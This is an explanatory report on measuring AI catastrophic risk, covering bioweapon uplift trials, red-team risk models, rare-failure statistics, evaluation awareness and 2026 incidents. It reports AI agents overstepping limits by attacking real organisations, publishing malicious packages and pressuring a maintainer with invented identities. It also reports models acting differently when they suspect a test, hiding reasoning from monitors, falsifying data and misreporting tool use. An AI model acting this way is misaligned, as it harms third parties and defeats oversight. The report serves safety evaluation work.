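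The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

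Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The observed ratio is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. The often-quoted uplift of 1.4 comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards to the results of all five tasks, because nine completions were too few to draw strong conclusions from.

| Quantity | Ratio, AI to internet only | 95% interval | Probability that AI helps |
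|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not estimated |
| Core tasks, from the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A "typical" task of this kind, from the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

The model gives a ratio above 1 because the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The pooled figure is a reasonable use of sparse data, but it depends on how the researchers combined the tasks, which they decided after seeing that few people had finished.

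All three intervals include ratios below 1 and ratios above 2, so the results neither show material uplift nor rule it out. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The 1.42 ratio also can't be assumed to hold for other tasks. In cell culture, where the baseline success rate is 55.3%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.81, whereas a task that almost everybody fails without help leaves room for a much larger one. The ratios for separate tasks can't simply be multiplied either. Three independent steps at 1.42 each would give a combined uplift of nearly 2.9, but the model's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32.

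### How many people a conclusive trial would need

Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates than participants achieved. They assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately predicted 12% and 27%. If the researchers' assumptions were right, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a statistically significant result (90% power). At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

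The standard formula shows how large a trial would have to be to detect a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the power. The middle bracket measures how much the two groups' results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. The formula gives about 430 people per group, or 860 in total, more than five times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and would need about 340 people per group.

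Smaller effects and rarer successes are harder still to detect. Researchers would need about 2,000 people per group to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 7.1% (an uplift of 1.42), and about 4,700 per group to detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%. A trial of a task as hard as a real attack is therefore impractical, even if it were safe to run.

One way around this is to measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is the best evidence in the trial that the models were useful. But it bears on risk only if people who get further would eventually finish, and most didn't finish within eight weeks.

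The participants' experience suggests why. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell between weeks two and eight. The models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task. Participants who used them more did no better in cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. These findings contrast with Anthropic's argument, in a post on biological risk, that a capable model could act as a real-time assistant and supply practical knowledge that is otherwise hard to obtain. However, a more practised user might have got more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

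### From capability tests to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic can't run a trial with hundreds of people before every release, so it relies mainly on quicker evidence about a model's abilities. It compares this evidence with two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 ("CB" stands for "chemical and biological"). According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

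CB-2 concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced group would otherwise have to recruit. thezvi notes that the August wording is narrower than the earlier wording because it covers only the replacement of scarce human experts. He accepts that as the main scenario but worries about neglecting other ways a model could help.

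The evidence includes tests on realistic biological tasks, comparisons with expert performance, uplift trials and the impressions of experts who have used the model. None of it automatically sets a threshold. In February, for instance, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge but judged that it couldn't yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, or give novices enough help to develop them. Some later decisions rested partly on comparisons between models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model.

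Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic has not declared CB-2 crossed for any model. The case that the later Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold rested mostly on the model's failure to supply strategic judgement, original ideas at an expert level and well-calibrated technical advice. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the verdict but criticises its dependence on a few experts.

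thezvi doubts that poor strategic judgement is much protection. An attacker might have a sound plan and lack one piece of technical knowledge, in which case a single exchange with a model could make the difference. An expert who grades a model on its ability to direct a whole project could miss this. The average ratio from a trial could miss it too, because a large benefit to a few people looks the same as a small benefit to everyone.

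### What it means to act as though a threshold is met

Anthropic also applies safeguards before it is sure that a model needs them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its latest model at the time, did not require the stricter protections known as ASL-3. It had prepared them anyway because it expected later models to be increasingly likely to meet the threshold for needing them, and Claude Opus 4 became the first model it released with them. Treating a threshold as met is a precaution, and does not mean the company has concluded that the model is dangerous.

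Applying filters can be the right decision even when the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold. Suppose unnecessary filters do 1 unit of harm, through refused legitimate questions and extra computing, and leaving filters off a dangerous model does 100. Filters are then worth having whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds about 1%. An outsider who knows only that the company applied filters can't tell whether it thinks the chance is 2% or 90%. Calling Mythos Preview's crossing "probable" was a stronger statement, but it was still about what the model could do.

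Capability is only one factor in the risk, and the others are poorly known. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August discussion of novel weapons puts the chance that each threat actor attempts one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 at 1–10%, and the chance that a successful actor uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these ranges gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten actors, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest totals that thezvi quotes.

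Those two totals differ 400-fold, while the ends of the interval around 1.42 in the laboratory trial differ less than fourfold. So even a perfect measurement of uplift, which would mainly inform the second factor, would leave most of the uncertainty. thezvi also thinks several of the ranges are too low, particularly the one for use, and objects that the chance of success must depend on how much AI helps.

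The upper end is hard to reconcile with an ordinary reading of "low". One in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects a novel weapon to be at least ten times as damaging. A 0.2% chance of such a weapon would therefore carry about twice the expected damage of the 1% chance. AI may not be responsible for all of that risk, but the "low" rating makes sense only if it refers to probability alone or if Anthropic thinks the true figure is well below the top of its range.

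### Converting safeguard tests into risk

Capability tests leave out the safeguards. Companies usually test the safeguards by paying a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past them. But a list of the red team's successes doesn't show how much danger remains.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a time-based way to make the conversion. They first assign numbers to verbal risk levels. Experts then write a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of the red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how long this takes and scores the usefulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The resulting curve shows how many requests a person can get answered with a given amount of effort.

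The risk in any one situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time *t* on it, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across those people. The developer calculates *R* without the AI model and again with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

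The red team's results enter through *p*(*t*). Somebody who has to spend time getting past safeguards reaches the same chance of success as a user of an unprotected model, but later:

p_safeguarded(working time + evasion time) = p_unprotected(working time)

In an invented example, ten people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.3% chance with an unprotected model, so the model raises the expected number of successes from 0.01 to 0.03 a year. The chance with the model is proportional to the time spent working. If evading the safeguards takes 50 of the 100 days, the chance falls to 0.15% and the expected number to 0.015, which removes three-quarters of the added risk. If somebody then publishes a method that cuts the evasion time to five days, the expected number rises to 0.0285 and nearly all of that protection is lost.

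At the other extreme, if evasion took 90 days, the chance would be 0.03%, lower than without AI, and the formula would imply that the model reduces risk. A sensible attacker would stop using the model, so the developer should count the added risk as zero.

In this scheme, the Hong trial provides one point on the curve for an unprotected model, since the classifiers were off and participants had up to 156 hours, but it can't provide the rest of the curve. The number of attempts, the damage and the time people would spend come from expert judgement.

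Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their version, including that the model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. They say that some of the six are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. They also acknowledge that the method is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. thezvi imagines such a case, in which an attacker lacks only one piece of knowledge. A delay of several days on a single question might not matter to that attacker.

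The red team must also be at least as good as the attackers it stands in for. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had completed its goal for internal red-teaming ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers, which paid outsiders for the weaknesses they found. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. But thezvi reads the August report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new ways past the safeguards, so performance at the level of the bounties is not a safe upper limit on what attackers could achieve.

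Safeguards can also get worse after release, as more people look for weaknesses, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for as long as the model is in use. In their simulation, which used example inputs, the risk did not pass the limit until three months after the safeguards failed completely, because attacks take time to prepare. A developer that responded within a month would be quick enough, provided it noticed the failure. Anthropic took eleven months to fix the gap in its classifiers' coverage.

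The proposal describes it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its advantage is that a critic can change one input and see how much the result changes. If a developer published the red team's time curves alongside its ratings, outsiders could at least replace the company's guesses about attackers with their own.

### Attackers, persistence and newer models

Uplift trials cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack. Developers see some attempts. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to judge how AI changed its speed, scale and depth, but the report covers only cases that the company caught on its own models. The number of attempts may also depend on uplift, because people are more likely to try an attack that looks feasible. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 and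 doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of successes would be 2.84 times as high.

An attacker's persistence is equally hard to infer from volunteers. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and barred them from studying the tasks outside the sessions. An attacker could work longer hours for years or give up after a bad week. AI might also affect persistence. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and early success could keep someone going who would otherwise have stopped.

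The trial also didn't require participants to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, combine the separate tasks into one project or turn the product into a weapon. An attempt could fail at any of these steps, and AI might help more or less with each than it did with the laboratory tasks.

Above all, the models have changed since the trial. The newest one tested, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to novices using mid-2025 models. It doesn't limit the possible uplift from Mythos Preview or later models, and it was never meant to cover the expert teams that CB-2 concerns.

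## What repeated tests can say about rare failures

The most direct way to learn how often a model fails is to run it many times and count the failures. For the most serious failures, the count is usually zero. The true rate could still be above zero, but a count of zero puts an upper limit on it that depends on the number of runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same small probability *p* of failing on every run, where a failure might be deleting a company's backups without permission. Its chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

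(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, ten thousand runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, on the failure rate. If people then use the model ten million times, a failure rate of 0.03% would produce about 3,000 failures.

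The bound means that any failure rate above 0.03% would produce no failures in 10,000 runs less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability of the rate being below 0.03%. It also isn't a best guess, and the true rate may be far lower. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure in the 10,000 runs would raise the 95% bound only to about 0.047%, so a perfect record is not much stronger evidence than a nearly perfect one.

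By the same rule, a developer would need 30 million test runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in ten million uses on average.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that test conditions match those of real use, and that somebody notices every failure.

Runs are not independent when they share a cause. If a developer writes 100 prompts and runs each one 100 times, it has 10,000 runs. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, those runs amount to only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%.

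A mismatch between testing and use can be worse. Suppose that 1% of real use is of a kind the tests never include, such as work in an unfamiliar programming language. The clean record gives no information about that 1%, where the model might fail every time. The upper bound for all use is then about 1.03%, and more runs of the same tests could never bring it below 1%. The unit of counting also has to match. An agent that works for six hours has more chances to fail than a chatbot that answers one question, so a failure rate per answer can't be used as a rate per working session.

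The bound is inversely proportional to the fraction of failures that reviewers catch. If they catch only a fifth, the bound becomes 3/(0.2 × 10,000), or 0.15%, which allows up to 15,000 failures in ten million uses. A developer can estimate the fraction by planting known failures and counting how many the reviewers find, although real ones may be harder to spot. If the fraction could be close to zero, the clean record sets no useful limit. This is why so much of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities.

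### Why testing alone can't establish very high reliability

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, which still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that no existing method could show that complex software met a requirement like this.

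Their argument starts with a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing. For an observer with no other information, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting *t* equal to *t₀* gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For an even chance of running another billion hours without a failure, it must first run a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

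An observer can also bring in confidence from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the program was designed. In the simplest version of the calculation, this prior confidence acts like *b* extra hours of clean running:

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

If the target is an even chance of a million clean hours and the test lasts 1,000, then *b* has to be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence must exist before the test begins. Such prior confidence needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources too weak. A good record with earlier products, for example, supports only a modest claim. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, that leaves a 1-in-12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Anthropic's argument from continuity rests on more than a count of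 successes, but the formula also makes such an argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones. No convincing measure of similarity between programs existed to test that assumption.

Testers first find the faults that cause failures most often, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A developer who retrains a language model to remove an unwanted behaviour has the same problem, because the failure-free runs from before the retraining came from a slightly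 different model.

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a million test runs is feasible. But customers can run thousands of copies too, and the limit that the rule of three puts on expected failures in deployment depends on the ratio of tests to uses.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test that records only success or failure discards information about near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to forecast failures. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". Queries with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion will both almost certainly pass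 a single test, but the first is much more dangerous.

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words or by sampling many answers.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line to how they rise with the number of queries.
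4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The line is straight only after a transformation. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that for many kinds of data the logarithm of the highest probability should follow a power law in the number of queries. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, a developer who has not seen a single harmful answer can still forecast a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

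Besides studying the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one query produces a harmful answer, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of about 250-fold. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a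 developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. A smaller, more realistic test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only about 1.5-fold. The researchers also forecast how often different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The errors for the worst case were similarly small. However, a model's answers to such questions may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

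The method relaxes the rule of three's requirement for more tests than uses, but it keeps the other assumptions. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. They gave no margin of uncertainty for their forecasts, and each forecast rests on ten data points, so an unlucky sample can shift it considerably. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six, and nobody could check the result before release.

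### Forecasts checked after release

Later work at OpenAI checked such forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. An automated grader counted the bad replies, both in this test and later in real conversations with the released model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

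The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. On GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model gave a better prediction for 9 of the 20 kinds. The simulation was no more accurate than this assumption overall, and was mainly useful where behaviour had changed.

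The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. If the simulation had copied the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

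These forecasts cover fairly common faults. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. A developer that sampled risky conversations at 100 times their natural frequency would count each failure among them as a hundredth of a failure. This works only if the developer knows in advance which conversations are risky, and a new ability may create risks in conversations that no earlier user has had.

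### Ten runs out of 122

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes serious failures in tests from July 2026. AISI set agents built on seven models a cybersecurity challenge inside simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

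The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates compatible with it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.082, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 4.5% to 14.4%. The pooled figure combines models with very different failure rates. The table uses the same formula for each group except the one with no failures, whose bound comes from the rule of three.

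| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 6.8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

These intervals understate the uncertainty because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity.

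The 8.2% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

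Converting the result into a rate for real use would take at least two more numbers:

rate in use = share of similar uses × failure rate in them × fraction that safeguards miss

If one use in 10,000 resembles the test and safeguards stop nine failures in ten, about 8 failures would get through in ten million uses. If one use in 100 resembles the test, about 820 would. AISI measured only the failure rate in the test, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs show that the behaviour is possible and, for Mythos 5, that it is not rare under these conditions.

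Small changes in test conditions can greatly change how often a model fails. AISI later built a fully simulated test of the same kind for OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When they more explicitly ruled it out, the rate fell thirtyfold, to 2 of 500. The ranking of models can also change between tests. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI found such attacks more common with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of OpenAI's own, however, Sol attacked a planted decoy system in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

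A report that a model "never" failed means little without the number of runs, since zero failures in 300 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can break the assumption that test conditions match those of use, even when the tasks are identical. If the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, then tests and real use sample different populations of behaviour.

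Suppose that a model fails in 1% of the runs that it takes to be real and never fails when it suspects a test. It recognises 99% of tests, and it mistakes 5% of real uses for tests. The two failure rates are

in tests: 0.01 × 1% = 0.01%
in use: 0.95 × 1% = 0.95%

The failure rate in the tests is 1/95 of the true rate. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 test runs will all be clean. If they are, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the true rate. More testing would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests. If the developer could identify the 100 or so runs in which the model did not suspect a test, it could use those alone, but the upper bound would then be 3%.

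Measurements on OpenAI's models show how different test runs and real conversations can be. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The model may identify tests less often while working than when asked afterward. A second measure was how often the model mentioned being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

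Awareness appears to be increasing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of the older GPT-5.5's, at the same reasoning setting. It also gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data in 17 runs. The 95% interval for the rate of falsification is narrow, from 0.11% to 0.27%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because of the model's awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

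Tests may also overstate the risk, because a model that believes its environment is fake might do things it would otherwise avoid. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. But a model can also hold this belief in a real environment, where its actions have real effects. Other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

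One of developers' two main answers is to discard the runs in which the model shows awareness and check whether the result holds. This catches only awareness that the model writes down. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Developers can also build tests from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. OpenAI gives another model a copy of the original files and has it imitate the responses of these outside systems. With all such aids, a judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

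OpenAI used this approach to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference that would be unlikely by chance alone. The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge picked Astra's simulated runs 42.6% of the time, and Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of them, against 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would have caught every case.

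## Incidents and safeguard failures as a check on earlier ratings

The failures that came to light in 2026 happened outside planned tests, under conditions nobody had meant to create. Several of them contradicted assumptions Anthropic had made when it rated its risks in February.

### Models that broke into real organisations

Anthropic measures hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. The models run without the safeguards of released products, so the exercises are safe only if the simulation is cut off from the internet, as Anthropic believed it was. The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's February report has headings for ordinary internal use, the coding tool Claude Code, proposed code changes, and security, but none for test environments.

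On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three models had reached the real internet during these evaluations and broken into three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it identified the target as real. In every case, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

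The earliest of these breaches dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found all three cases by the next day. The records had been good enough to reveal the breaches, but nobody had checked them. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed the breaches either.

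In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts included a fourth breach, in January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic had therefore rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" only weeks after the model attacked real systems, without knowing about the attack.

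METR based some of its confidence in that verdict on the model's weeks in public use without a major incident. The January breach doesn't contradict that record, because it happened in testing before release, but it was relevant and METR didn't know about it. Knowing might not have changed the verdict. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the breach was no more severe than the others, and a breach of this kind is far less severe than a global catastrophe. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, but it didn't disclose the January breach until September.

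### What the figure of 141,006 runs counts

Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. This looks like a rare case in which both the number of serious failures and the number of runs are known. The three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate attempts. Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, with a 95% interval from 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 11,000 under the Wilson formula used for the AISI tests. But those four attempts shared a cause, and counting them as one event gives 1 in 47,000, with an interval from 1 in 138,000 to 1 in 16,000.

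The calculation is correct for the runs that Anthropic reviewed, but it doesn't give the chance that a model with an open connection attacks somebody. Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access", so the connection may not have been open in all of them. When thezvi criticizes the company's monitoring, he treats them all as if it was, which goes further than Anthropic's wording. If only 200 of the runs had been online, the failure rate among them would have been 3%.

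The fourth incident can't simply be added to the numerator, since it came from transcripts outside the 141,006. After finding it, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. Depending on the denominator, the rate varies nearly 3,000-fold:

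| Breaching runs | Denominator | Rate | Problem with the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,006 runs in the July review | 1 in 23,500 | Includes an unknown number of runs that were offline |
| 7 | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million | A web address in a transcript doesn't prove access |
| 7 | 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 69 million | Includes training runs and tests unrelated to hacking |

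Other evidence suggests the rate is much higher when a model has both an open connection and a reason to use it. When AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, the model took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The low rate in the July review therefore probably reflects how rarely the opportunity arose more than how the model behaves when it does.

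Outsiders can't settle this from what Anthropic has published. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered his question about which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, outsiders can't apply a rate based on these runs to anything else.

### Eleven months without biological filters

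The February rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible", and it relied partly on classifiers that block dangerous requests. The Next Web reports that these classifiers had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate it. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Together they produced about 133 million exchanges.

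A marker intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Because logging was off, a reviewer who looked only at the logs would not have noticed that blocking was off too. Outside vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic conceded in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The February estimate may have been sound for the traffic Anthropic knew about, but it left out these platforms as a route to the model.

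To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

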